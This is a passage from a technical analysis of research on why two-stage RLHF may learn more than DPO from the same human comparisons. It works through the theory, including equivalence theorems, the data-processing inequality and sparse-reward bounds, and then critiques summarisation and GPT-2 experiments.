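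The assumption is strong for real data. If each response appears in only one pair, the best-fitting unrestricted policy gives every rejected response zero probability, which a language model can approach but not reach. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) avoid the assumption by redefining when the classes match. They require the explicit reward models to match the log-ratios β log(π/π_ref), whereas Swamy and colleagues match them to the log-probabilities. The policy that DPO returns is then the best one for the fitted reward, so the two methods perform equally well even if neither class contains the right answer.

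### Why fresh samples add no human information

Swamy and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on the classes matching. It uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. By this theorem, a result that depends on a source only through a data set cannot contain more information about the source than the data set does.

Here the source is what people prefer, and the data set is the list of pairs they judged. When the reward model scores a fresh response that no person has seen, the score is a prediction from those earlier judgements. Ranking any number of fresh responses this way adds no human judgements, and fitting the reward model may lose some of the information in the original ones. In principle the second stage doesn't need samples, because one could compute the soft-optimal policy from the reward model by working backwards from the last token.

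The argument assumes that the reward model has no other source of information. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the reward model and the policy start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same preferences. Training the reward model on extra comparisons, or building it from a stronger language model, would add information.

In one case, fresh samples have no effect on average. The SPIN method trains on pairs that rank a human-written response above one the policy has just produced. Swamy and colleagues prove that with a linear loss, the average update is identical to that of ordinary training on the human-written responses. The policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so the adjustments from its own samples average out to zero. This result requires no assumptions about reward or policy classes.

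The data-processing inequality limits how much information reaches the learner, but not how well the learner uses it. Given the same examples, ERM over cutoff rules was guaranteed to learn, while ERM over all functions was not. Two-stage RLHF could therefore still do better than DPO with the same human data.

### When one of the classes is too small

Shi and colleagues examined what happens when the true reward is outside the reward class or the best policy is outside the policy class. They assumed unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, so any difference between the methods comes from the classes. They measured a policy's value as its expected true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference.

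Their counterexamples use three responses. Suppose A and B both have a true reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, the reference policy chooses at random and β = 1. The best policy returns A and B equally often and almost never returns C.

We now restrict the policies so that the log-probability of C is midway between those of A and B, which differ by at most 4. Such a policy can make A more probable than C only if it makes C more probable than B. A similar restriction on reward models puts the reward of C midway between those of A and B. The table gives the value each method reaches.

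| Which class is restricted | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Policies only | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Rewards only | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Both, in the same way | 8.0 | 8.0 |

When only the policies are restricted, RLHF learns the true rewards and then looks for the best policy available. It chooses one that returns A 87% of the time, C 12% and B 2%. By symmetry, it could equally favour B. Returning B so rarely is worthwhile because A is just as good and C becomes rarer.

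DPO instead fits the policy to the comparisons. Judges nearly always prefer A to C, which favours policies that choose A more often, but they also nearly always prefer B to C, which favours policies that choose B more often. These effects cancel, so DPO returns the random policy, which chooses C a third of the time. In general, when the reward class contains the true reward, RLHF finds the best policy in the policy class, so DPO can at most equal it.

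Restricting the rewards instead reverses the result. The reward model fitted to the conflicting comparisons now gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF stays at the reference policy. DPO can use any policy, so with unlimited data it finds the best one. Whenever the policy class contains the best policy, DPO reaches it and RLHF can at most match it.

If both classes have the same restriction, the two methods tie because they fit the same function.

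### What fresh human judgements can change

Shi and colleagues also studied a version of online DPO in which the labels for fresh pairs come from the true preferences, as though people judged every new pair. The data-processing argument doesn't apply to this version. When only the policies are restricted, online DPO still can't do better than RLHF, because RLHF already finds the best policy in the class. In the example above, online DPO again returns the random policy, even when the pairs are chosen with PILAF, a method designed to bring DPO's loss closer to the value it should maximise.

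When both classes have the same restriction, online DPO can beat the other two methods. This happens if the true rewards of A, B and C are changed to 24, 12 and 0. Offline DPO gives all three comparisons equal weight. Two of them push the policy towards A, but the preference for B over C pushes it away. The resulting policy returns A 59% of the time and has a value of 15.6. RLHF produces the same policy.

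Online DPO draws its pairs from the current policy. As the policy returns A more often, fewer pairs compare B with C, so that comparison has less influence. The policy moves to the edge of its class, where it returns A 87% of the time and has a value of 20.3. By then only 1.6% of the pairs with two different responses compare B with C.

With unlimited data, offline DPO already has the preferences for every pair, so the improvement here comes from giving more weight to the pairs that matter to the current policy. The labels still have to be right, though, and a reward model with the same restriction would rank C above B, so this example doesn't show that fresh labels from a fitted reward model would help.

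If both classes are too small and don't match, either RLHF or DPO can do better, even if one class contains the other. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the true rewards for A, B and C are 1, 1 and 0, but the only function in the reward class wrongly ranks C above B. RLHF still reaches a value of 0.729, compared with 0.667 for DPO, because optimizing the wrong reward happens to make C less common.

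In another example, Shi and colleagues enlarge the reward class by adding a function that fits the preferences better than any other member. RLHF selects this function and produces a worse policy than DPO, though only by about five millionths. Their conclusion that better reward learning leads to better policies is therefore not always true if "better" reward learning means a closer fit to the preferences.

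### Tests on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues then compared RLHF with their version of online DPO on GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 answers from a safety data set. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward, so they could calculate the correct preference for any pair of answers.

They restricted the policy class by freezing the first half of the network's layers during training. They restricted the reward class by training only the reward model's last block of layers and its output layer. In the unrestricted case, RLHF used the true reward. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

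RLHF did better when only the policy was restricted, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was. Both results match the theory. When both were restricted, online DPO did better, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a reward model that was too weak. The theory allows either result in that case, so this comparison doesn't test it. They also didn't test the tie that the theory predicts when the classes match.

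With neither restricted, Shi and colleagues multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 and 4. RLHF had a clear advantage at the largest scale, even though both methods have the same optimum in theory. They attribute this to online DPO taking a less direct route to the optimum when rewards are large. Online DPO learns from preference probabilities, which hardly change once the difference in reward is large. A difference of 4 gives a probability of 98.2%, and doubling it to 8 raises this only to 99.97%.

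These tests favour online DPO whenever the reward model is weak, because online DPO gets its labels from the true reward while RLHF relies on the weak model. A developer with a fixed set of human judgements would not have such labels. The tests are also small, and freezing layers is only a rough way to ensure that a class lacks the right answer.

The assumption of unlimited data also fails when the set of judgements is fixed. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF can then learn the reward from fewer comparisons than DPO needs, even when both classes contain the right answer.

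## The argument that fine-tuning through a reward model is proper learning

Swamy and colleagues offer a general explanation for why two-stage RLHF might learn more than DPO from the same comparisons. Their equivalence theorems predict that the two methods should perform equally well when the explicit and implicit reward models form the same set of functions, but in practice two-stage RLHF usually performs better.

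The explanation assumes that, for many tasks, the reward is a simpler function than its optimal policy. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they could represent both. Limited preference data may therefore be enough to find a fairly simple reward model, which reinforcement learning then turns into a policy. This two-stage method searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches every policy the network can represent. Swamy and colleagues call the two-stage method proper learning and DPO improper learning. They present the explanation as a hypothesis and say they found less evidence against it than against its rivals.

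### Rewards that are simpler than policies

A task has a generation-verification gap if judging a response is simpler than producing a good one. Suppose a prompt is a logical formula over 20 true-or-false variables, and a response is a string of 20 bits that sets their values. The reward is 20 if the values satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. A reward model only has to substitute the values and check each clause. A policy has to find values that work, and no known method does this quickly for every formula as the number of variables grows.

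Swamy and colleagues measure a function's simplicity by the depth of the circuit that computes it. They argue that if P ≠ NP, some problems have verifier circuits of polynomial depth but no generator circuits of polynomial depth. The measure should be size instead, because a circuit of depth little more than n can compute any function of n bits if it is allowed to be exponentially large. The argument also needs a somewhat stronger assumption, which most complexity theorists believe too, because P ≠ NP doesn't by itself rule out small circuits. Even with these corrections, the argument shows only that generating is harder than verifying for some tasks. Whether good summaries are harder to write than to recognise is an empirical question.

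### Searching for a goal in a maze

A simple reward can reduce the search. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze, where a model can learn the reward just from comparisons in which a path that reaches the goal without crossing a wall beats some other path. Learning the best policy directly requires examples that determine the best direction at every cell.

Suppose the maze has 400 cells and the learner knows where the walls are, but not where the goal is. A policy assigns one of four directions to each cell, so there are 4^400 policies. But there are only 400 possible goals, each with one optimal policy, given a fixed rule for breaking ties. If the learner considers only those 400 policies, the finite-class bound shows that 212 random cells labelled with the correct direction are enough for an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence. If it considers all 4^400 policies, the bound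 is 11,183.

Both figures are upper limits, but a learner that must allow for all 4^400 policies does need more data. It can only guess at cells it hasn't seen, so it needs about 1,080 examples, enough to see 93% of the cells, to reduce its average error to 5%.

The learner that looks for the goal also has to use it to work out the directions. This takes computation but no further examples, because the walls are known. The same is true of language models, since choosing a token adds it to the text.

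Deriving the policy from the reward is easy in a maze, but it may be very hard in the logic example. If a formula has only one solution, a policy that guesses at random finds it about once in a million attempts. Until it does, every response has the same reward, so reinforcement learning has no signal to learn from. A pretrained model may start well above random guessing, but the second stage may still become harder as the gap between generation and verification widens. The hypothesis better suits tasks like the maze, where learning the policy directly takes a lot of data but deriving it from the reward takes a manageable amount of computation.

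### The older argument about demonstrations

Swamy and colleagues trace the argument to Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches someone perform a task, infers a reward that explains the behaviour, and derives a policy from that reward. The maze learner that infers the goal works this way. Behavioural cloning instead fits a policy directly to the demonstrated actions.

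*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives a precise version of this argument for question answering. The learner trains on one correct answer to each question, though other answers may also be correct. The paper assumes that the rule for which answers are correct belongs to a limited class, but it doesn't limit how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. With 1,000 questions and two correct answers to each, a single rule is compatible with 2^1000 different demonstrators. The learner doesn't need to identify which of them gave the answers it saw, because either answer is acceptable.

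The paper gives a method that answers nearly as well as the demonstrator, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rewards. It also shows that maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations can fail in this setting. This is good evidence that a reward can be easier to learn than a policy. However, the data are demonstrations rather than preferences, and the result assumes that the reward class is limited.

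### When both classes are equally large

Swamy and colleagues point out that Ng and Russell's argument implicitly assumes far fewer reward functions than policies, whereas developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy. In the equivalence theorems, the two sets of functions are identical, so any bound based on counting functions gives the same number of examples for both.

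Swamy and colleagues therefore rely on the soft preference that trained networks seem to have for simple functions. They list several possible sources of this preference, including gradient descent and the network's architecture, but don't choose between them.

The weighted version of the finite-class bound can differ between two models that represent the same functions. Suppose that training an explicit reward model gives the true reward a weight of 2^−20, while training a policy gives the same function a weight of 2^−200 because expressing it through token probabilities takes a much longer description. If the labels contain no noise, the bound for 5% error with 99% confidence is 370 comparisons for the reward model and 2,865 for the policy.

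These weights are invented. Testing the idea on real networks would require measuring how complicated the learned functions are, which Swamy and colleagues suggest doing by examining the circuits inside trained reward models and policies.

### A theorem about two procedures

Swamy and colleagues prove one theorem about the hypothesis. It starts with any chosen set of rewards, which they call simple. One procedure fits a reward from this set to the preferences and then finds its soft-optimal policy. The other fits a policy directly, as DPO does without a reference policy, but considers only policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the set. The theorem shows that both procedures return the same policy under two conditions:

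- the policy class contains the soft-optimal policy for the fitted reward;
- the set of simple rewards contains the implicit reward of the directly fitted policy.

The earlier prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Let the simple rewards be the evenly spaced ones, which give A, B and C rewards of 2w, w and 0 for some number w. Suppose judges compare each pair four times. A beats B three times, B and C each beat the other twice, and A beats C every time. The best-fitting value of w is 1.03, and its soft-optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.674, 0.240 and 0.085.

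The direct procedure considers only policies in which the ratio of A's probability to B's equals the ratio of B's to C's. Each of these policies predicts the same preferences as the evenly spaced reward it comes from, so fitting the policies gives the same best fit as fitting the rewards. The general proof uses the same fact.

Taken literally, the condition on the implicit reward is hard to meet. The log-probability of a response equals its reward minus log Z(x), and in the logic example Z(x) depends on how many solutions the formula has. Counting solutions can be much harder than checking one, so the set might contain the reward but not the implicit reward. But preferences depend only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the proof still works if the reward and the implicit reward differ only by a constant for each prompt. This is always true if the policy class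 contains the soft-optimal policy for every simple reward.

The theorem doesn't establish whether the restriction helps. An unrestricted fit to the same 12 comparisons gives probabilities of 0.777, 0.134 and 0.089, which are further from the correct 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 than the restricted fit's probabilities are. The restricted fit did better because the true rewards happen to be evenly spaced. If they had been 2, 0 and 0, the restricted fit would not have reached the right policy with any amount of data.

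The proof doesn't rely on the rewards being simple, since the theorem holds for any set of rewards, including complicated or wrong ones. The theorem also doesn't compare either procedure with unrestricted DPO or show that ordinary reward training stays within a simple set.

### Why a one-to-one match is not enough

Apart from constants for each prompt, every reward has exactly one soft-optimal policy and every such policy has exactly one reward. It might seem to follow that the two are equally easy to learn. Swamy and colleagues explain why they may not be, using the soft Q-function. For a partial response s and a possible next token a, this is

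Q(s, a) = log(sum of e^r over all complete responses that begin with s and then a).

The soft-optimal policy chooses each next token with probability proportional to e^Q. A language model similarly computes a number, called a logit, for each possible token and makes the token's probability proportional to e raised to that number. Its logits are therefore soft Q-values, apart from a constant that cancels. Rafailov and colleagues observed this about DPO in 2024.

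Suppose responses consist of two digits, with rewards of 2 for 11, 0 for 10, and 1 for both 01 and 00. The Q-value of starting with 1 is log(e² + e⁰) ≈ 2.13, and the Q-value of starting with 0 is log(e + e) ≈ 1.69, so the soft-optimal policy starts with 1 about 61% of the time. Computing this probability requires the rewards of all four responses before the policy writes its first digit.

With 20 digits, each Q-value for the first digit is a sum over 524,288 possible endings. If the formula in the logic example has one solution and it begins with 1, the soft-optimal policy starts with 1 about 99.9% of the time. To do this, the policy must compute the first digit of the solution before it writes anything, while the reward model only has to check the finished string.

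Converting Q-values to probabilities takes only exponentials, and converting them back takes only logarithms, but getting either from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Swamy and colleagues conclude that fitting log-probabilities, as DPO does, is as hard as learning the policy.

This argument has a gap. Converting a reward into a policy may take a lot of computation, but the hypothesis is about the number of examples. If the two sets of functions are the same, a learner with unlimited computing time could search either one and return the same answer. Any difference in the number of examples needed must come from the soft preference for simple functions, which depends on how a model represents them. A short rule for scoring finished responses may become very long when written as a probability for every token, so training could favour it in one form but not the other.

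The DPO loss also depends only on each response's total log-probability. For the response 11, the log-probabilities of the two digits are −0.50 and −0.13. When they are added, the Q-value of the first digit cancels out, and the total is −0.63, which is the reward of 2 minus the constant log Z(x) = 2.63. A policy could therefore rank the responses in the data correctly while some of its token probabilities are wrong. Razin and colleagues have argued that an implicit reward model can learn to judge responses without learning to generate them.

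In Shi and colleagues' version of the argument, the Q-function averages over the ways a reference policy might continue the response, so it depends on that policy as well as the reward. They conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, which would explain why developers can often use a small reward model. In 2022, for example, Ouyang and colleagues trained a policy with 175 billion parameters using a reward model with 6 billion.

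### A sparse reward with a dense policy

Shi and colleagues also constructed a task in which DPO provably loses the simplicity of the reward. Each response consists of two tokens, and the reward has two parts. One is a weighted sum of the first token's d features, with only k nonzero weights. The other is a single feature of the second token, whose value also depends on the first token through another set of d weights, most of which may be nonzero.

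A reward model takes both tokens as input, so it can use the value of this last feature directly and only has to learn the k nonzero weights. A policy has to choose the first token before the second exists, so to choose well it must account for how the first token will affect the second part of the reward. Its weights for the first token are therefore the sums of the sparse and dense weights. Almost all of these sums may be nonzero, even though the reward depends directly on only k of the first token's features.

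The theorem measures the error in the estimated difference in reward between two responses, squared and averaged over the n pairs in the data. Both methods know the correct weight for the second token. Ignoring constants, the results are:

- For reward learning with an exact search over sets of k features (the ℓ0 method), the error is at most k·log d/n.
- For reward learning with a Lasso-type penalty (the ℓ1 method), the error is at most √(k·log d/n).
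- For DPO, maximum likelihood has an error of at most d/n, and every estimator has a worst-case error of at least this order once n is of order d² log d.

The table gives these quantities for d = 1,000 and k = 10.

| Comparisons | Reward, exact search | Reward, Lasso-type penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0069 | 0.083 | 0.1 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.000035 | 0.0059 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0000069 | 0.0026 | 0.0001 |

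With 2,000,000 comparisons, the exact search has an error about 14 times smaller than DPO's, but exact sparse search is computationally hard in general. The guarantee for the practical alternative is about 12 times larger than DPO's error. That guarantee is better than d/n only below about 14,500 comparisons, while the lower bound for DPO requires on the order of d² log d comparisons, which is about 6.9 million. Depending on the constants, even 2,000,000 may be too few for the lower bound to apply. Where it does apply, only the computationally hard method is guaranteed to beat DPO.

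The slower rate proved for the practical method may reflect a weakness of the proof rather than the method. In linear regression, the Lasso comes close to exact search when the features are not nearly linearly dependent, and the theorem already assumes well-behaved features. A sharper analysis might show that the practical method achieves the faster rate here too.

The results for the final policies are weaker. With exact search, the value of the RLHF policy falls short of the best possible by at most order √(d·k·log d/n). In the worst case, DPO's policy falls short by at least order d²/n, again once n is of order d² log d. The DPO bound shrinks faster as n grows and drops below the RLHF bound at about 14.5 million comparisons. In this example, ignoring constants, the theorems therefore prove that RLHF produces the better policy only between about 6.9 and 14.5 million comparisons.

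The lower bound also assumes that the DPO learner doesn't have the dense weights. But these weights are built into the features of the second token, which the reward model is allowed to use. A policy learner that recovered them from the same features could subtract them and search for the remaining k weights. It would then be solving the same sparse problem as the reward model and could reach the same error. The theorem therefore shows a disadvantage of fitting the policy without the dense weights.

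### How far the result extends

The size of the advantage depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite measurements by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. At that sparsity, with 1,000 features, the advantage of exact search over DPO would fall from a factor of 14 to between 2 and 3.5, again ignoring constants.

The difference in sample complexity also depends on how the policy generates text. Shi and colleagues note that there is no difference if the reward and the policy both use the same weighted sum of features of the whole response. It appears only when the policy has to choose one token at a time. Their proof covers two-token responses, though they expect the same effect in longer ones. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) builds a fine-tuning method on the idea that rewards can be easier to learn,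 but it describes the strongest separations as resting on "stylized constructions" and uses them only as motivation.

Without sparsity, the comparison can favour DPO. Nika and colleagues studied linear rewards in 2024, measuring expected reward without the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Shi and colleagues summarise their results as follows: when the reward class contains the true reward, the statistical error is of order √(d/n) for RLHF and d/(βn) for DPO. With d = 1,000 features, β = 0.1 and n = 2,000,000 comparisons, these are 0.022 for RLHF and 0.005 for DPO. If the policy needed 100,000 features while the reward still needed 1,000, DPO's error would rise to 0.5. RLHF's advantage here therefore depends, as in the older argument, on the reward class being much smaller than the policy class.

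Shi and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by training GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety data set. They trained some models on judgements about which answer was better and others on which was safer. The explicit reward models and DPO started from the same fine-tuned model, and all reached at least 85% accuracy on the training data. As the number of comparisons fell, explicit reward models did better than DPO's implicit ones on both kinds of judgement.

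This agrees with the theorem's prediction but doesn't test the reason for it. The experiment didn't establish that the rewards were sparse, and 9,000 is less than d² for any d of 95 or more, so the lower bound probably doesn't apply. The experiment also compared how well the models learned the reward, rather than the quality of policies trained with them.

### Whether "proper" is the right word

If the class consists of the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, a proper learner must return one of them for every data set. Reward training in two-stage RLHF doesn't rule out a complicated reward. A large enough network could fit the judges' choices even if they followed a complicated rule or chose at random. Reward training may tend to find simple functions, but it isn't restricted to them. The learner that gave extra weight to cutoff rules was improper for the same reason.

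Reinforcement learning is also only approximate, so the final policy may not be optimal for the fitted reward, even if that reward is simple. If the hypothesis class is all the policies the network can represent, both two-stage RLHF and DPO are proper, because both return a policy in that class.

The set of simple rewards doesn't seem to be fixed either. Swamy and colleagues suggest that training may produce increasingly complicated reward models as the data grow, each still simpler than its soft-optimal policy. They expect the advantage of RLHF to disappear with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine the policy everywhere. Letting complexity grow with the data is sensible, but it differs from choosing a class in advance and staying within it.

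For 3-term DNF, leaving the class saved computation but used more data. Swamy and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a similar trade, and that it may be a bad one for fine-tuning. Under the hypothesis, two-stage RLHF makes the opposite trade, using extra computation to generate and score responses so that it can learn more from the same human judgements. This is attractive when judgements are scarce and there is enough compute for reinforcement learning.

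The argument doesn't show that a learner has to use two stages. If DPO could consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, then by the theorem it would do as well as RLHF under the stated conditions. Swamy and colleagues don't know how to enforce this restriction except by fitting a reward model first, and they describe reinforcement learning as the most convenient method they know of.

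## Experiments on summarisation that test the argument

Swamy and colleagues tested their explanation by training small language models to summarise Reddit posts. They first compared online and offline training on the same human judgements. Further experiments tested rival explanations for online training's advantage, including two on tasks where their own explanation predicts no difference between the methods. The advantage looks real, but the results of most later experiments fit more than one explanation.

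### The design

The models come from Pythia, a family of open language models, and have 1.4, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters. Swamy and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 posts with human-written summaries. Both routes started from the resulting model and used the same 92,900 human comparisons between pairs of summaries.

In the offline route, they ran DPO on the comparisons. In the online route, they trained an explicit reward model on the same comparisons and used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post for online DPO. They generated all the summaries in one batch before training, so "online" here means a single round of fresh samples.

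Using DPO in both routes means that they share the same loss, unlike in some earlier comparisons. Xu and colleagues, for example, compared offline DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a different loss. Swamy and colleagues also tuned offline DPO extensively, and it scored significantly higher than in earlier papers, so they weren't comparing online training with a weak baseline.

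To score a model, they gave GPT-4o a post with two summaries, one from the model and one from a person, and asked which was better. The win rate is the percentage of posts for which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary. They used 600 test posts and averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. A single run's win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points when it is near 50%. For the difference between two such win rates, the standard error is about 2.9 points, or 1.7 if each is an average of three runs and all the errors are independent.

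### Online against offline DPO

| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO from the starting model beat offline DPO by 6.4 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger. Both took the same number of training steps, so longer training can't explain the difference. For the smaller model, online DPO also raised the score of a policy already trained with offline DPO from 49.7 to 59.3. A second pass of offline DPO with as many steps reached only 52.2. An explicit reward model could therefore improve a policy that had already trained on the same human comparisons.

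The gains from online training might have come from exploiting quirks of GPT-4o, not from better summaries. In the first version of their paper (March 2025), Swamy and colleagues checked this with a measure that doesn't involve GPT-4o. It combines how well the policy fits the preference data with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Online DPO improved the offline DPO model on this measure too. This result makes exploitation a less likely explanation, although a good fit to comparisons doesn't guarantee good summaries.

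Swamy and colleagues emphasise that only the training data differ between the routes, but the data differ in several ways at once. The human comparisons involve summaries from many different policies, and the judges sometimes make mistakes or disagree. The online pairs come from the policy being trained, pair the best of 25 summaries with the worst, and have labels that always agree with a single reward model. Any of these differences could help DPO, whether or not the reward is simpler than the policy.

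The settings aren't quite identical either. According to the appendix to the version submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Swamy and colleagues multiplied the model's logits by 10 for online DPO to match the way they had sampled the summaries. This magnifies differences in log-probability, so the same β of 0.05 imposes a different penalty than it would without the scaling. The reference policy can differ too. A second pass of offline DPO still penalises distance from the starting model, while online DPO that starts from the offline DPO model penalises distance from that later model, which leaves the policy freer to move.

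These differences matter for the rival explanation that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close enough to the reference. Swamy and colleagues argue that this can't be the full explanation because both routes use the same penalty for moving away from the reference. But the DPO loss applies the penalty only through the responses in the training data. If those responses are unlike what the policy now generates, the penalty may have little effect on its behaviour. Because the two routes apply the penalty to different data, the fact that they share it does little to weaken the rival explanation.

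### More than twice as many posts

Fresh samples might make a good policy easier to find, even if they add no information. Swamy and colleagues compare this to filling in extra cells of a Sudoku grid, which makes the puzzle easier even though the original cells already determine the solution.

To test this, they also used the posts from the first fine-tuning stage in online DPO, generating summaries of the posts and ranking the summaries with the same reward model. The win rate rose from 56.1 to 56.6 for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 for the larger one. Both gains are well within sampling error. They say the added posts nearly tripled the training set, but the sizes they list imply that it grew from 92,900 to about 210,000, a factor of 2.3.

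The result is evidence against a benefit that keeps growing with the number of samples, but the benefit may level off well before 92,900 posts. The rival explanation concerns the difference between having no fresh samples and having some, so a better test would run online DPO with far fewer posts, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000, to see where the advantage appears.

Xu and colleagues had suggested that offline training has to escape more poor solutions on the way to a good one. Swamy and colleagues reply that the same loss should be equally easy to minimise in both routes. But how easy a loss is to minimise depends on the data as well as the formula, so this reply isn't conclusive.

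### Narrower training data

The best public reward models train on comparisons from many sources, and the human comparisons in these experiments cover summaries from many policies. Perhaps explicit reward models make better use of this variety than policies do. If so, narrower data should reduce the advantage of online training.

Swamy and colleagues built a narrower data set by sampling two summaries of each post from the 1.4-billion-parameter starting model and asking GPT-4o to choose the better one. They then repeated the comparison.

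| Training on the smaller model | Human comparisons | Narrow data, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 56.8 |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 65.2 |

They emphasise the last row, where online DPO still added 8.4 points to the offline DPO model, compared with 9.6 before. The gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on varied data, which weakens the rival explanation. However, this experiment didn't include a second pass of offline DPO for comparison, and in the main experiment a second pass accounted for 2.5 of the 9.6 points.

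The middle row fits the hypothesis less well. When both routes began from the starting model, the advantage of online DPO fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising because online DPO was now relabelling samples from the same policy, using a reward model in place of GPT-4o. But summaries were no easier to write than before, and no harder to judge. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that their hypothesis predicts the same difference between online and offline training whenever the relative difficulty of writing and judging is unchanged.

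A simpler explanation is that offline DPO benefits from training on samples from its own starting policy. The narrow data provided such samples, so online training added less. This is at most suggestive, because GPT-4o also replaced the human judges, and the 4.4-point fall is less than twice its standard error even if the three runs had independent errors.

### Explicit and implicit reward models as judges

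Tajwar and colleagues suggested that reward models handle responses unlike those in the training data better than policies do. To test this, Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds of reward model on held-out human comparisons: explicit ones, implicit ones from DPO, and implicit ones trained without a reference policy. They measured likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the human judge's choice. Random guessing would score 0.5.

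| Reward model | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Implicit, no reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Implicit, from DPO | 0.526 | 0.545 |

The explicit models did best at both sizes. Since the held-out comparisons resemble the training data, implicit models must have some disadvantage besides poor performance on unfamiliar responses.

Swamy and colleagues then tested the reward models on less familiar responses using best-of-N sampling, in which a policy generates N summaries and the reward model picks one. They used values of N up to 25 and sampled from both the starting model and the offline DPO model. For large enough N, the explicit models picked the best summaries and the DPO models the worst, in the same order as their likelihoods. This agrees with the rival explanation, which Swamy and colleagues say they haven't refuted.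 They argue that it doesn't explain why models with the same starting point and data should differ on familiar comparisons. Their own explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn something as complicated as a policy.

Two features of the design make the likelihoods hard to interpret. First, likelihood depends on the model's confidence as well as its ranking accuracy. Suppose a model ranks 75% of pairs correctly and its two scores always differ by 0.2. It gives the human choice an average probability of 0.525. Multiplying all its scores by 5.5 would raise that average to 0.625 without changing any rankings. DPO multiplies its log-ratios by a β of 0.05, so its low likelihood may partly reflect small differences in score.

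Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking. The second problem remains, because the models were trained with different settings. The explicit models had a learning rate ten times higher than the implicit ones and processed 64 comparisons at a time instead of 128, so they took about 1,450 training steps while the implicit models took about 730. Swamy and colleagues chose the lower learning rate because it produced better DPO policies, but it may not be the best rate for training a judge. Some of the explicit models' advantage could therefore come from the settings.

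The settings are unlikely to explain everything, because Shi and colleagues also found that explicit reward models did better than implicit ones in GPT-2-large, especially with little data. The size of the advantage is less certain. In the table, the difference between explicit models and implicit ones without a reference falls from 0.026 to 0.012 as the models double in size. With only two sizes, it isn't clear whether the difference would keep shrinking in larger models.

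### Small reward models

The hypothesis holds only if good summaries are easier to recognise than to write. To test this, Swamy and colleagues used reward models of all three sizes to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. When the policy had 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model with 1.4 billion did almost as well as one with 6.9 billion. When the policy had 1.4 billion, larger reward models brought no clear improvement, but making the policy larger did improve the summaries. The researchers conclude that the reward can be learned with a smaller network than the policy.

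A small reward model evidently learns most of what a larger one can from these comparisons. This may be because the reward is simple, or because 92,900 imperfect human judgements contain too little information for a larger model to do better. The choice among samples was also limited. Swamy and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which raises each token's probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so the model nearly always generates the most probable tokens. If the 25 summaries are very similar, even a perfect judge can't pick a much better one than a mediocre judge would.

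The effect of policy size is also a poor measure of how complicated the preferred behaviour is, because a larger pretrained model writes better and understands posts better before it sees any preferences. To compare the two tasks fairly, we would need to know how large a network must be to learn the preferences in each form, separately from the size it needs to read and write in general.

### Smaller sets of comparisons

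If online training does better because it needs fewer comparisons, its advantage should disappear once there are enough of them. In the first version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues trained both routes on progressively smaller fractions of the data. Online DPO from the starting model had a roughly constant advantage of 10 to 12 points.

They suggest that even the full data set is far too small for the advantage to disappear. That is possible, but the reward model may also become more complicated as data are added, so the hypothesis is compatible with almost any pattern over the range tested. We would also expect a constant gap if online training helped for a reason unrelated to the amount of data, such as better choice of training pairs. The experiment therefore doesn't favour the hypothesis over its rivals.

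The size of the gap is also uncertain. The version submitted to ICLR omits this experiment, and its scores for the same comparison on the full data differ by 6.4 and 5.9 points, well below 10 to 12.

### Two-word summaries

Swamy and colleagues also made the riskier prediction that online training should bring little or no benefit when responses are as easy to write as to judge. If a response is a single token, the policy can compute its probabilities directly from the rewards of the possible tokens, without planning ahead. They approximated this case by limiting summaries to two words, with a maximum of five tokens instead of 53.

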